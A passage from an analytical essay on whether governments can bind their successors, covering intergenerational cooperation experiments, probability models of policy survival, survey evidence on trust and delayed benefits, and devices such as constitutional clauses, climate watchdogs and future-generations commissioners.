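β × *p* ≥ (20 − *z*) / (50 − *z*).

If *z* is 10, the right-hand side is one quarter, so a player with a β of 0.4 holds back if her confidence is at least 62.5%. If the other players are greedier and she can take only 5, the right-hand side is one third, and she needs to be about 83% confident. A player with no concern for the future never holds back, however much she trusts the others. If a player decides alone, distrust of others can't affect her choice.

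But the same behaviour could come from what psychologists call moral wiggle room. A player in a group may be too confident that the others will save the resource, or pretend to be, and use this as an excuse to take more. The experiment did not measure what players expected of one another, so it cannot distinguish this from distrust. The difference matters in practice because assuring people that others will do their share should help distrustful players to cooperate, but may give those looking for an excuse a better one. A rule that binds everyone would deal with both distrust and excuse-making.

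The size of the effect may not carry over to public policy. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to a science festival probably care more about the environment than most people do. Participants also earned only €2.58 on average, and giving up a few euros is easier than giving up a job in a coal mine. If the stakes were high enough, many more people might empty the resource even when alone, and the gap between the treatments would shrink.

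Some features of the game also make restraint easier than it would be in real life. Players chose for every position before they knew which they would get, which gave them a reason to imagine coming later. They knew the exact safe limit. Their successors were other visitors to the same events, and the game took about ten minutes. Five such generations cannot show what happens when people have decades to build industries that depend on taking too much, or when the victims are not yet born.

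No real generation consists of one person, either. A government comes closest, since it can decide for everyone, but it answers to voters who each bear part of the cost. The result suggests that a government might find more public support for restraint than people's individual behaviour implies, but it does not show that voters would accept a large cost.

### How concern for successors varies

Even if most people care about their successors to some degree, their concern can be weak or easily forgotten. Experimenters have changed this concern by making fairly small adjustments to the game.

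In an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* reports that 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member represented future generations. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two online or laboratory-style games, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, in which knowing that a later generation would bear the consequences made sustainable outcomes more likely. Moderate payments alone did not, but payments combined with this knowledge worked best. Some apparent selfishness may therefore be inattention, which is easier to correct.

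Who the successors are also matters. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two games, one in which researchers sorted 1,393 people into arbitrary groups and another, with 1,781 people, in which the groups were Japan and China. In both, people made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfish ones when they would go to the other group. If governments behave the same way, a party may take more care over what it leaves to an ally than to a rival. This is a guess, because nobody in these games was competing for office.

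Self-interest can reinforce concern for others. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves in the next generation. This made them more cooperative, except when the researchers also played the sound of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made players feel part of a larger crowd, and so less likely to benefit from their own restraint. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs testing. Players with the 50% chance were in a similar position to a party that expects to return to power, or to voters who will live under the next government.

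### When successors can undo the work

The experiments described so far are a weak test of distrust between generations. In the intergenerational goods game, a group that holds back leaves the next group a full pool, which benefits that group whether or not it holds back too. A player needs to trust her successors only if she cares about the generation after them, or if she thinks wasteful people don't deserve her help. With the half-finished tunnel, by contrast, the first government's money is wasted if the third cancels the project.

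*Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2014) compared games in which the same people make decisions throughout with games in which new people take over. The long-term problem was harder to solve when new people took over, partly because each generation had too little incentive to care about the next. But it was harder even when the experimenters aligned the incentives of all the generations perfectly, which suggests that indifference is not the only problem between generations.

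*Climate Policy Commitment Devices* (Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which each player's payoff depends directly on what later players do. Two units of fossil fuel lie in the ground, and three players move one after another. Each may take one unit, if any is left, and earns 6 by doing so. At the end, each player earns 8 if the climate is stable. The chance of a stable climate is 100% if both units remain in the ground, 50% if one does, and zero if neither does. Each unit left at the end is therefore worth an expected 4 to every player.

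Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out what the last player will do and then reasoning back to the first. We assume here that each player cares only about her own earnings.

1. If the third player finds two units, she earns 8 by leaving both and an expected 10 by taking one (6 for the fuel and 4 for the other unit). If she finds one unit, she earns an expected 4 by leaving it and 6 by taking it. She takes a unit in either case.
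2. The second player can foresee this. If she finds two units, she earns 6 by taking one, because the third player will take the other. If she leaves both, the third player will take one and she earns an expected 4. If she finds only one unit, she earns 6 by taking it and nothing by leaving it for the third player. She also takes a unit in either case.
3. The first player can foresee both decisions. If she takes a unit, the second player takes the other and she earns 6. If she leaves both, her successors take them and she earns nothing. So she takes one.

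The players end up with 6, 6 and 0, a total of 12. If all three had left the fuel alone, they would have earned 8 each, or 24 in total.

Both selfishness and distrust can lead a player to take a unit in this game. If the first player is sure that the others will hold back, she earns 10 by taking a unit and 8 by leaving it, so holding back loses her 2. If she is sure that they will take whatever they can, she earns 6 by taking a unit and nothing by leaving it, so holding back loses her 6 and doesn't protect the climate. A moderately generous person might accept the first loss but refuse the second. Perez makes the same claim about present voters.

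Dengler and colleagues then added an option called Solar. For a cost of 1, the first player can prevent the other two from extracting anything, as if she had developed a renewable source that left them no use for the fuel. She can still take a unit herself. The table shows the expected earnings.

| | First player | Second player | Third player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No Solar, and every player is selfish** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
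| **First player buys Solar and takes a unit** | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| **First player buys Solar and takes nothing** | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| **No Solar, and all three hold back** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

A selfish first player would choose the second row. She takes her own unit, stops the others from taking theirs, and ends up 3 better off than without the device. The total rises from 12 to 17, but the second player is worse off than if nobody had bound her. Anyone assessing a commitment should check whether the government is restraining its successors while exempting itself. The third row is much fairer and leaves the first player only 2 worse off than the second row does.

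In the experiment, groups of three played under five different rules, voted on which to use, and then played repeatedly under one rule, with feedback so that they could learn. Dengler and colleagues report that players exhausted the resource under the basic rules and preserved it under the Solar rule. Players chose the Solar rule when they could vote, even though it wasted money that full voluntary restraint would have saved. They were apparently willing to pay to avoid relying on their successors' goodwill.

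Another rule, Certainty, comes closer to isolating distrust. Under it, taking even one unit is certain to destroy the climate. A selfish third player who finds both units now prefers to leave them, because leaving them earns her 8 and taking one earns her 6. So the first player has no selfish reason to extract if she trusts the others. If she doubts them, she compares a certain 6 with a chance of 8, and needs to be more than 75% confident that both will hold back. Players extracted less under this rule than under the basic one. A known threshold can therefore partly substitute for a commitment device, although its effect depends on where the threshold lies and whether people believe in it.

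The payoffs limit what we can learn from the game about distant generations. The first player receives 8 if the climate is stable at the end, and so does the last. Dengler and colleagues chose this to represent people who already care about the far future, not to measure how much people care. The game fits a series of governments with largely the same voters better than it fits birth cohorts that never meet. In the game, solar also reduces later extraction to zero and nobody can reverse it, whereas real investments in technology only make a return to the old fuel less attractive.

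### Forecasting successors and binding them

*Forward-Looking Belief Elicitation Enhances Intergenerational Beneficence* (Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,378 people decided whether to contribute to the next generation. Each subject started with more or less money, depending on whether the predecessor had contributed. Asking subjects to forecast what future generations would do raised the share who contributed from 46% to over 60%. If distrust of successors holds people back, these forecasts might have been expected to reduce contributions.

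The effect was strongest among people whose predecessors had given them nothing. Such people tend to give less in turn, so one generation's failure affects the next. Bosetti and colleagues describe how this plays out over time. Let *a* be the share who contribute after a predecessor who did not, and *b* the share who contribute after one who did. In the long run, the share of generations that contribute settles at

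*a* / (1 − *b* + *a*).

If *a* is 40% and *b* is 60%, for example, half of all generations contribute in the long run. Raising *a* to 60%, so that people no longer hold their predecessors' failure against their successors, increases that share to 60%.

Bosetti and colleagues think the forecast worked mainly by moving people's attention from the past to the future, though they describe their evidence for this as suggestive. The forecast did not make successors any more reliable, and nobody promised the subjects anything. The result supports prompting people to look ahead, but it does not show that they contribute more because they became confident that others will continue.

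Perez has since tested his own proposal more directly in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025), an experiment in which players could bind later generations to keep cooperating. According to the abstract, players widely supported using the binding device despite its costs, more chains preserved the common pool when it was available, and later generations tended to keep using it. Halali and Perez call the motive "long-sighted altruism", because people gave up money to help generations beyond the next one. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects or the price of the device, so we can't judge from it how much protection players got for their money.

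Players' willingness to pay suggests that many of them worried about what their successors would do. A player who cared only about the next generation could have left it a full pool, and one who trusted every later generation would have had no need to bind any of them. Later players kept using the device, which is also encouraging because it suggests they did not see it mainly as an imposition by their predecessors.

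The higher survival rate is harder to interpret. A device that stops later players from emptying the pool will keep more pools full even if it doesn't change how much the first generation is willing to give up, and Perez's claim about present voters concerns that willingness. To test the claim, an experimenter would have to compare how much the first generation sacrifices when its successors are bound and when they are free, while keeping the cost of the sacrifice the same.

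## Judging whether support today depends on later governments

Perez also claims that people may refuse to pay for a long-term policy if they expect later governments to drop it. Whether they have good reason to refuse depends on what today's payment would achieve if a later government did drop it. A half-dug tunnel is useless, so a tunnel's supporters need to know how likely later governments are to finish it.

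### A chain of governments

Suppose a policy costs *c* now and yields a benefit *b*, but only if *n* later governments all continue it. Let *p* be the continuation probability, the chance that the next government keeps a policy it inherits. If *p* is the same for every government, the chance that all of them continue is *pⁿ*, and the policy is worth supporting when

*pⁿ* × *b* > *c*.

An 80-year task has to survive 16 five-year terms. The table shows how likely that is and how large the benefit must be to justify the cost.

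| Chance that each government continues | Chance that all 16 continue | Benefit needed per £1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | £5.40 |
| 95% | 44% | £2.27 |
| 98.6% | 80% | £1.25 |
| 99% | 85% | £1.17 |

If each of 16 successive governments has a 95% chance of keeping a policy, the policy has only a 44% chance of surviving them all. Small gains in reliability are therefore worth a lot. Suppose a policy costs 10 and yields 20 if every government keeps it. Its expected benefit is 8.8 when each government is 95% reliable and 17 when each is 99% reliable. A voter who rejects the policy at 95% should accept it at 99%, even if the commitment device that raised the reliability cost another 6.

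The formula assumes that each government decides independently, which is often wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that a policy is so popular that every government will keep it, and that otherwise each government has a 90% chance of keeping it. The next government is still 95% likely to keep the policy, but the chance that all 16 do is 59%, rather than the 44% given by the formula. A policy that has outlasted three changes of government is also more likely to be the popular kind, so voters learn more about its prospects as time passes.

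In practice, *p* also differs between governments. If 15 governments are each 99% likely to continue the policy and one hostile government has a 50% chance of stopping it, the policy has a 43% chance of lasting, about the same as with 16 governments at 95%. Restraining the hostile government would raise that chance far more than making the other 15 slightly more reliable. The risk can also grow over time. Jacobs and Matthews (2008) note in *Does Timing Matter?* that a policy which builds up savings gives later politicians a reason to raid them, and a larger fund is presumably a greater temptation.

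The model also assumes that the benefit is all or nothing, as with a tunnel, but few policies are like that. If each government that continues the policy adds a sixteenth of the benefit, and nobody can undo what it has added, supporters can expect about two thirds of the total when *p* is 95%, compared with 44% in the original model. Spending may also stop when the policy does, which would further reduce the risk.

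### When expected default makes action more worthwhile

For some problems, a government has reason to do more now because its successors may default. Suppose a pollutant's harm grows with the square of total emissions, so each extra unit does more damage than the one before. The present government and its successor can each emit 2 units or cut to 1. The table shows the total harm.

| | Successor cuts | Successor does not cut |
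|---|---|---|
| **Present government cuts** | 2² = 4 | 3² = 9 |
| **Present government does not cut** | 3² = 9 | 4² = 16 |
| **Harm that the present cut prevents** | 5 | 7 |

Cutting one unit now prevents 7 units of harm if the next government does nothing, but only 5 if it cuts too. If *p* is the probability that the next government cuts, a cut now prevents an expected 7 − 2*p* units of harm. If the cut costs 6, a present government that cares about the total harm should make it only when *p* is below one half. A guarantee that the next government will cut would therefore remove the present government's reason to act.

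Economists call two efforts complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. Let *D*(*E*) be the harm from total emissions *E*, and let *x* and *y* be the cuts made now and later. The benefit of the cuts is the harm they prevent, and the cross-derivative of that benefit with respect to *x* and *y* is −*D*″(*E*). If each extra tonne of emissions does more harm than the last, *D*″ is positive and cuts now and later are substitutes. If harm is proportional to emissions, *D*″ is zero and a cut made now is worth the same whatever later governments do.

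A threshold can reverse the result. Suppose the pollutant does no harm until total emissions exceed 2 units, and then does 12 units of harm all at once. Cutting now prevents all 12 units of harm if the successor also cuts, and none if it doesn't. The two efforts are now complements, even though the pollutant and the possible cuts haven't changed. People who disagree about whether to wait for a guarantee may be disagreeing about how harm rises with emissions.

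The same reasoning applies to other long tasks.

| Task | What remains if successors stop | Effect of expected default on the value of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Digging a tunnel | Nothing useful | Lowers it |
| Wiping out a disease | Temporary relief, since the disease can spread again | Lowers it |
| Saving for future pensions | Whatever successors have not spent | Lowers it |
| Building a sea wall that needs regular repair | Protection for a few years | Lowers it |
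| Building a sea wall that needs no repair | Lasting protection | Raises it, if successors would otherwise have built one |
| Cutting a pollutant whose harm accelerates | Less pollution in total | Raises it |

Perez's claim makes most sense for tasks that successors must finish or maintain. Where present and later efforts are substitutes, a voter who refuses to contribute because later governments won't do their share is mistaken about the consequences, at least if she cares about the harm. She may still refuse because she thinks it unfair to make a sacrifice that others will dodge. A commitment binding later governments could then win her vote, although the sacrifice would achieve less than it would without the commitment.

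### Delay and distrust

If people doubt that governments will keep their promises, a policy should lose support the longer its benefits take to arrive, because more governments will have the chance to cancel them. Jacobs and Matthews tested this in February 2008 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,067 American adults. Everyone read a short brief about Social Security, the US state pension, which was heading for a shortage of money. A modest tax rise and benefit cut now would avoid much larger ones later. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the brief that put the shortage 5, 10 or 40 years away.

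Support was lower when the benefit was more distant. On a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.40, support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree. People did not react to the rate of return, which fell from roughly 15% a year to 2% in some versions and stayed constant in others.

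The researchers then separated people who thought the government wasted "a lot" of tax money from those who thought it wasted less. Willingness to pay fell by 18.4 points out of 100 among the distrustful group when the benefit was 40 years away instead of 5, but the delay made no detectable difference among the more trusting group.

The continuation model would produce much the same pattern. Forty years is eight five-year terms. Moving the benefit from one term away to eight lowers its chance of arriving from 99% to 92% for a voter who thinks each government is 99% likely to continue, and from 90% to 43% for a voter who puts that likelihood at 90%.

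However, the split between trusting and distrustful people is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result was also clear only for one of their three questions about trust and one of their three measures of support, and it was strongest among people who had not read a reassurance that the reform would work. On the combined measure of support, the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

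The question about waste also doesn't measure what people expect from later governments, since someone can believe that governments waste money without expecting the next one to cancel anything. If she thinks a little of the fund will be wasted each year, she will prefer an early benefit to a late one, just as someone who expects repeal would, but a law against repeal would not reassure her.

Accounts differ on whether the reassurance reduced the effect of delay. In the 2008 draft, it barely raised people's confidence in the reform and did not significantly change the effect of delay on the combined measure. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that it significantly reduced the effect. Their journal article, *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), concludes that people's bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty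 about the long term.

A British experiment supports this conclusion indirectly, by making selfishness a less likely explanation. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in April 2023 to choose between pairs of life-saving policies. This conjoint experiment randomly varied each policy's cost, number of lives saved, policy area and delay to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

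People preferred earlier benefits, but support did not drop sharply once the benefits fell beyond their expected lifetimes. Among those aged 55 and over, moving the benefit from 10 years away to 30 made a policy 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Moving it from 65 years to 100 still reduced that likelihood by 8 points, although none of them would be alive at either date. Parents and people without children made similar choices. The number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 in their own lifetimes.

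Barnfield suggests that uncertainty about long-term promises explains the preference for earlier benefits, but he did not measure what people expected of later governments. People may instead have cared more about those closer to their own time. These explanations are hard to tell apart in surveys. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard methods tend to confuse attitudes to risk with attitudes to time.

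### Who controls the money

A more direct approach is to keep the policy the same and vary who runs it or what rules protect it. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes three such experiments, all run online with representative samples of American adults. In one, people considered raising the petrol tax by a few cents per gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives, putting local governments in charge instead of Congress doubled support.

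These differences came from people's confidence that each body would keep its promises. But a body can break a promise without any change of government, and someone who distrusts Congress may distrust the members voting on the tax today. The experiment is therefore good evidence that credibility affects support, but it does not separate doubts about future politicians from doubts about current ones.

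The other two experiments tested budget rules. People were more willing to pay if the revenue went into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for a stated purpose. This held for policies from environmental protection to border control. Giving unelected, non-partisan officials control of the budget did little to reassure them. A trust fund comes closer to Perez's proposal because it limits what later politicians can do with the money, although it also limits present ones.

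The full article, Jacobs and Matthews's *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), attributes people's doubts to time inconsistency and to agency loss, which occurs when officials pursue aims other than those of the citizens they act for. A rule that people understand as protecting their money may ease both worries, while giving experts control of the budget may replace politicians people distrust with officials they cannot vote out. That would explain the weak result for unelected officials, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

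### Promises that later governments can reverse

The political scientists Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley (2023) asked about later governments more explicitly. In *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of their book *Uncertain Futures*, they report several surveys on whether people believe government promises to help workers and towns that will lose out when a country gives up coal, oil and gas.

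In an August 2022 survey, 3,018 Americans were asked to imagine that the federal government had promised to invest in their area for ten years. Only 29% were certain that the investment would continue, and the rest were either unsure or certain that the government would reduce it. In a separate survey of 2,015 people, 17% thought the government would keep a promise to send states and localities money to combat climate change. Trust in the federal government predicted the answers better than party or concern about global warming did.

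Gazmararian also set up booths at county fairs in a part of Appalachia that produces coal, oil and gas, where he surveyed 249 people in 2021 and 358 the next summer. Fairgoers were more likely than the national public to expect cuts. One explained that governments "always say they'll do more in the beginning". Local officials were also more pessimistic than the public. A Republican official in a fossil-fuel region of Colorado expected the majority party to change at least once in ten years, and said that promises would then change too.

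The 71% figure combines people who expected a cut with people who were merely unsure. A voter can be unsure about a promise and still think it worth backing. Under the continuation model, someone who puts the chance of delivery at 60% should support any policy whose benefits are more than 1.67 times its cost.

*Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up* (Gazmararian and Tingley 2022) reports three experiments on whether such doubts affect support, run within a national survey of about 1,100 people. In the first, people chose between tax credits meant to create renewable energy jobs in declining counties. The credits differed in size, length, bipartisan support, and who could reverse them. People preferred credits that nobody could reverse, and they preferred credits that took a vote of lawmakers to cancel over those that a president or governor could cancel. Low bipartisan support reduced approval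 more than any other feature.

A version that nobody can reverse is useful for measuring the effect of doubt, but few governments could honestly offer one. Comparing a law with an executive promise is more practical. *Making Government Policy Credible* (2023), another chapter of the book, also finds that laws are more credible and win more support than promises that a successor can easily withdraw.

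The second experiment offered retraining for wind and solar jobs, with loans to cover the tuition. In one version, people who could not find such a job within five years because too few existed would not have to repay. This was meant to deter later governments from letting the industry decline, since they would lose the loan money. Loan forgiveness made people more willing to enrol, but it did not increase support for the programme itself. On average, it also did not change how likely people thought a later government was to cut the investment. People may have been more willing to enrol because forgiveness protected them if no jobs appeared.

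The regulation experiment comes closest to testing Perez's claim. People imagined a rule against harmful pollution that would cause layoffs at the main employer in the area where they worked. The government would pay for retraining and local development. The experiment varied whether a future Congress could reverse this assistance and whether both parties supported it. Support for the regulation rose when Congress could not reverse the assistance and when both parties backed it, and people also became less likely to expect cuts.

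Although doubt about later governments lowered support, 69% of the sample still supported the regulation. Since 60% expected a later government to cut the assistance, at least 29% must have supported the regulation while expecting cuts. The regulation would prevent pollution even if the assistance ended, so these supporters' sacrifice would not be wasted, unlike money spent on half a tunnel.

In all these experiments, people expect to live under the successor governments, so the results provide little evidence about promises meant to last a century.

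### Low trust in Germany

Devine, Stoker and Jennings (2024), in *Political trust and climate policy choice*, found little sign in Germany that people who distrust their government are more easily put off by costly or uncertain climate policies, as we would expect if distrust reduces support. In October and November 2021, 1,558 people each made four choices, each between two packages of climate measures. The packages differed in seven ways, including their cost to the economy, their complexity, the amount of public support and when costs would rise.

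People with high and low trust made much the same choices on most features. Both groups preferred policies with more public support, which Devine and colleagues had treated as a sign that a policy would survive. The main differences were that low-trust people were less likely to choose packages that would raise the price of polluting goods such as plastic and electricity (43% of the time, compared with 48% for high-trust people) and more likely to choose packages that would impose higher costs on future generations (50%, compared with 45%).

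This result seriously challenges the idea that governments must restore trust before they can act on climate change. Devine and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction. They suggest that people rely on trust when they know little about a policy, and that the detailed descriptions gave their respondents a better basis for judging the policies. They also point out that most earlier research comes from the United States, where the proper role of government is politically contested.

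But the experiment is a weaker test of Perez's claim. People had to choose one of two packages, so the results don't show whether distrustful people would prefer no climate policy at all. The experiment varied when costs would arrive, whereas Jacobs and Matthews had varied when benefits would. It did not vary whether later governments could repeal a policy. The trust question concerned "the government in Berlin" just after one government had lost an election and before the next took office.

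It is safer for a designer to ask people directly whether they expect a particular policy to last than to infer from their level of trust whether they will accept long-term policies.

### When the parties disagree

In *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?*, a review of Gazmararian and Tingley's *Uncertain Futures*, Hopkins and Sigler (2024) doubt that credible policies will win over fossil-fuel communities. Many politicians who represent these communities do not accept that a move to clean energy is necessary. Hopkins and Sigler also argue that, in a polarized country, experiencing a policy may do little to change people's opinion of it. They cite the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, and Canada's carbon tax to suggest that support may not rise much even when a policy has the features Gazmararian and Tingley recommend.

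The objection is strongest against the finding on bipartisanship. Researchers can tell survey respondents that both parties support a programme, but a real government needs the opposition to agree, and an opposition that denies the problem has little reason to do so. Bipartisan backing, the feature that most increases public support, may therefore be unavailable where governments need it most. A president in this position can still pass a law instead of issuing an order if she has a majority, but half the country may expect the other party to try to reverse it. Gazmararian and Tingley surveyed 2,001 Americans in September 2022, a month after Congress passed a large climate law with no Republican votes in the Senate, and about half expected Republicans to try to reverse the law.

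Polarization also changes what voters want from a commitment. The continuation model describes voters who like a policy but doubt it will last. Voters who dislike the policy will see a guarantee of its survival as another reason to oppose it. If 55% of voters favour a policy and 45% oppose it, making it permanent may strengthen the support of the 55% and provoke the 45% to organize against it.

Distrust may nevertheless create support for more general binding rules. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026), a research centre at Florida State University, surveyed American adults in December 2025, when only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. Respondents who were more pessimistic about political leaders were more likely to support rules that limit partisan power whichever party is in office. This is a correlation, and limiting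 a party's power differs from committing it to an expensive programme. But the finding suggests that low trust can make people favour restraints on government even if it makes them less willing to pay for what government promises.

### What voters reward at elections

People can say yes in a survey without giving anything up, but a politician needs to know what they will do when they vote. Barnfield cites a 2009 paper by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, which found that American voters reward spending on disaster relief more than spending on preparation. Politicians who respond to this incentive invest too little in preparation, so later disasters do more damage.

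One possible reason is that people doubt whether governments will maintain what they build, in which case a commitment to pay for upkeep could help. Another is that relief is easier to see than prevention. A family knows when it has received a cheque after a flood, but it may never notice a flood that a drainage scheme prevented, and a promise about later governments would not change that.

Too much trust in later governments may also reduce support for acting today. If people expect a later government to compensate flood victims generously, they have less reason to pay for flood defences now. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the same expectation leads people to build houses on the flood plain. A commitment that encouraged preparation would have to limit future relief, and voters might dislike that even more than paying for the defences.

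A government can test a proposed commitment before pushing for it. It could describe the same policy, at the same cost, to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one group that a later government could not easily repeal it. Both groups would then say how likely they think the policy is to last, whether they support it, and whether they would still vote for a party that raised their taxes to pay for it. If the group told about the commitment is more confident that the policy will last but no more supportive of it, doubt about later governments was not what held people back. If the two groups answer alike on both questions, people may not believe the commitment.

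## Choosing a way to bind later governments

A commitment device works only if, at every future date, whoever holds power would lose more by abandoning the policy than by keeping it. Unless that loss is automatic, someone alive at the time must be able to notice that the government has abandoned the policy and impose the loss. The people who made the promise can't be relied on to do this, because they may be out of office or dead by then.

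Let *g* be what a government gains by stopping, *L* the loss that others can impose on it, and *q* the chance that they notice and do so. The government keeps the policy if

*q* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose a government would gain 10 by stopping a policy, but would face an 80% chance of a punishment equivalent to a loss of 15. The expected loss is 12, so the government carries on. But governments can often weaken a device before they break it, so a device works only if the total expected loss from doing both is also greater than the gain from stopping. If cutting a watchdog's budget brings bad publicity equivalent to a loss of 4 and reduces the chance of punishment to 20%, the total expected loss is only 4 + 3 = 7, which is less than 10, so the government stops.

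A binding device also has to work in bad years. Suppose stopping the policy is worth 10 to the government in most parliamentary terms, but 40 in one term out of five, when a war or recession leaves it short of money. A device that imposes a loss of 12 for stopping is enough to deter the government in only four terms out of five. If the bad terms come at random, a policy that must last for 16 terms has about a 3% chance of doing so.

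Most legal devices are meant to increase what a later government would lose by stopping a policy, or to make that loss more certain. Buildings and technology can instead reduce what it would gain by stopping.

### Constitutional clauses

An entrenched clause is usually as hard to pass as to reverse, but courts can order a government to obey it. *Governing for the End of the Month* (Chalali, 2026) reports that over 41% of national constitutions now mention future generations, mostly in provisions about the environment and natural resources.

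Many of these clauses are too vague to constrain a government. For example, South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to an environment that does not harm their health or well-being. A government accused of violating such a right can reply that it weighed the environment against jobs, and judges may not want to redo the weighing. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues) cites a 2020 case that environmental groups brought against Norway's oil ministry as an example of how courts may read such clauses narrowly or leave governments wide discretion.

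In *The Emergence of ‘Fixed Constitutional Commitments’ on the Environment* (2022), the legal scholar Ron Levy recommends constitutional clauses that state exactly how much a government must do. The provisions he describes are also hard to amend, and a court or independent commission can enforce them. Bhutan's constitution requires forest to cover at least 60% of the country for all time, and Kenya's requires at least 10%. New York's constitution bans logging in the state forest preserve. In 2021 the Australian state of Victoria entrenched a ban on fracking, which its parliament can lift only by a three-fifths vote in each house. Levy knew of no national constitution that made this kind of commitment on climate change as a whole.

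A numerical limit makes a breach easier to notice. Anyone with satellite images can estimate whether forest covers 60% of Bhutan, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether an environment is healthy. It is too early to say that Bhutan's clause has restrained anyone, because forest covers about 71% of the country and a government could clear more than a seventh of that forest without breaking the rule. Averchenkova and colleagues give much of the credit to sustained political will.

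Limits on public debt have had a harder test, because governments often want to borrow. Switzerland's "debt brake", which 85% of voters approved in 2001, requires the federal government to balance its budget over time. A qualified majority of parliament can allow extra spending in a crisis if it sets a timetable for repayment, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Switzerland now has one of the lowest ratios of public debt to national income in Europe, but it might have borrowed little even without the rule, given how many voters supported it. Germany's version limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of national income. The rule was strong enough for ordinary years, but pressure to rearm increased the gain from changing it, and in March 2025 the German parliament reached the two-thirds majority needed to exempt defence spending above 1% of national income.

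A clause may also fail because nobody can make the government act. South Sudan's 2011 constitution requires the government to pay part of its oil revenue into a fund for future generations, but the fund was still not fully operating in 2026.

Levy points out that the case for entrenchment is strongest where legislators are reluctant to act, which is also where they are least likely to vote for it. He suggests bypassing legislators where citizens can force a referendum by petition, as in Switzerland and several American states, or waiting for a flood or heatwave to produce a temporary majority. In Australian states, ordinary legislation can be enough to entrench a rule. This makes entrenchment easy to adopt, but a government could then require a larger majority from its successors than it needed itself.

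### Statutes with independent watchdogs

A simple majority can pass an ordinary statute, and a later one can repeal it. Australia's parliament created a carbon price in 2011 by a bare majority, and a new government soon abolished it. The earlier government had planned to put its climate policy to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who would study the issue and make a recommendation, but it dropped the idea. Levy speculates that an assembly's approval might have saved the law.

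Some climate acts try to make a breach more embarrassing. In his Verfassungsblog post, Perez gives the British and New Zealand acts as examples. Each creates an independent body that advises the government and reports on its progress, and parliament then reviews the reports. The body can't fine anyone, but it makes failure more visible, and voters, journalists and opposition parties can use its findings against the government.

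Perez accepts that a government could cut such a body's budget or refuse to appoint its members. He expects this to be politically damaging because the bodies are widely respected. That may be true of an established watchdog, but a new one has yet to earn that respect, so the device is weakest in its first years. Voters are also less likely to notice an empty committee seat than the repeal of a law. A designer can reduce the risk by fixing the budget for several years, setting deadlines for appointments and giving parliament a say in both.

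Averchenkova and colleagues suggest that governments should have to consider the watchdog's advice at critical stages of a policy and explain publicly when they reject it. This places little burden on governments and gives the watchdog's supporters something specific to criticize, but it still leaves the decision with the government.

### Offices for future generations

A few countries have gone further and created an office to represent future people on almost any subject. Israel, Hungary and Wales show how such an office can lose its powers or survive.

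Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee (World Future Council, 2016). He could demand information from state agencies, give opinions on bills and ask for enough time to prepare those opinions. Krajnyák (2023) explains in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* that asking for time amounted to an informal veto, because committees had to wait for him even when the law set a deadline for a decision.

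Shoham used this power rarely, and mostly behind the scenes. He knew that a commissioner who caused delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides" (quoted in Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017). His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission the next year. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it did not separate giving them facts from telling them what was morally right.

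Hungary's office was stronger. Parliament created it in 2007 and elected the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, in May 2008. He had a staff of about 40, according to a poster from the Converge project. He could tell a company to stop damaging the environment. If it refused, he could ask a court to forbid the damage and order the company to repair it. His term was meant to last six years.

It ended after less than four years. A new constitution and a related law merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one from 1 January 2012, and responsibility for future generations passed to a deputy, who cannot order companies to stop polluting. Fülöp had asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of his office, but the new chief ombudsman inherited the case and did not pursue it, so the court rejected it. The new constitution mentioned future generations several times, whereas the old one had not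 mentioned them. Krajnyák adds that the deputies have since gained more independence and staff.

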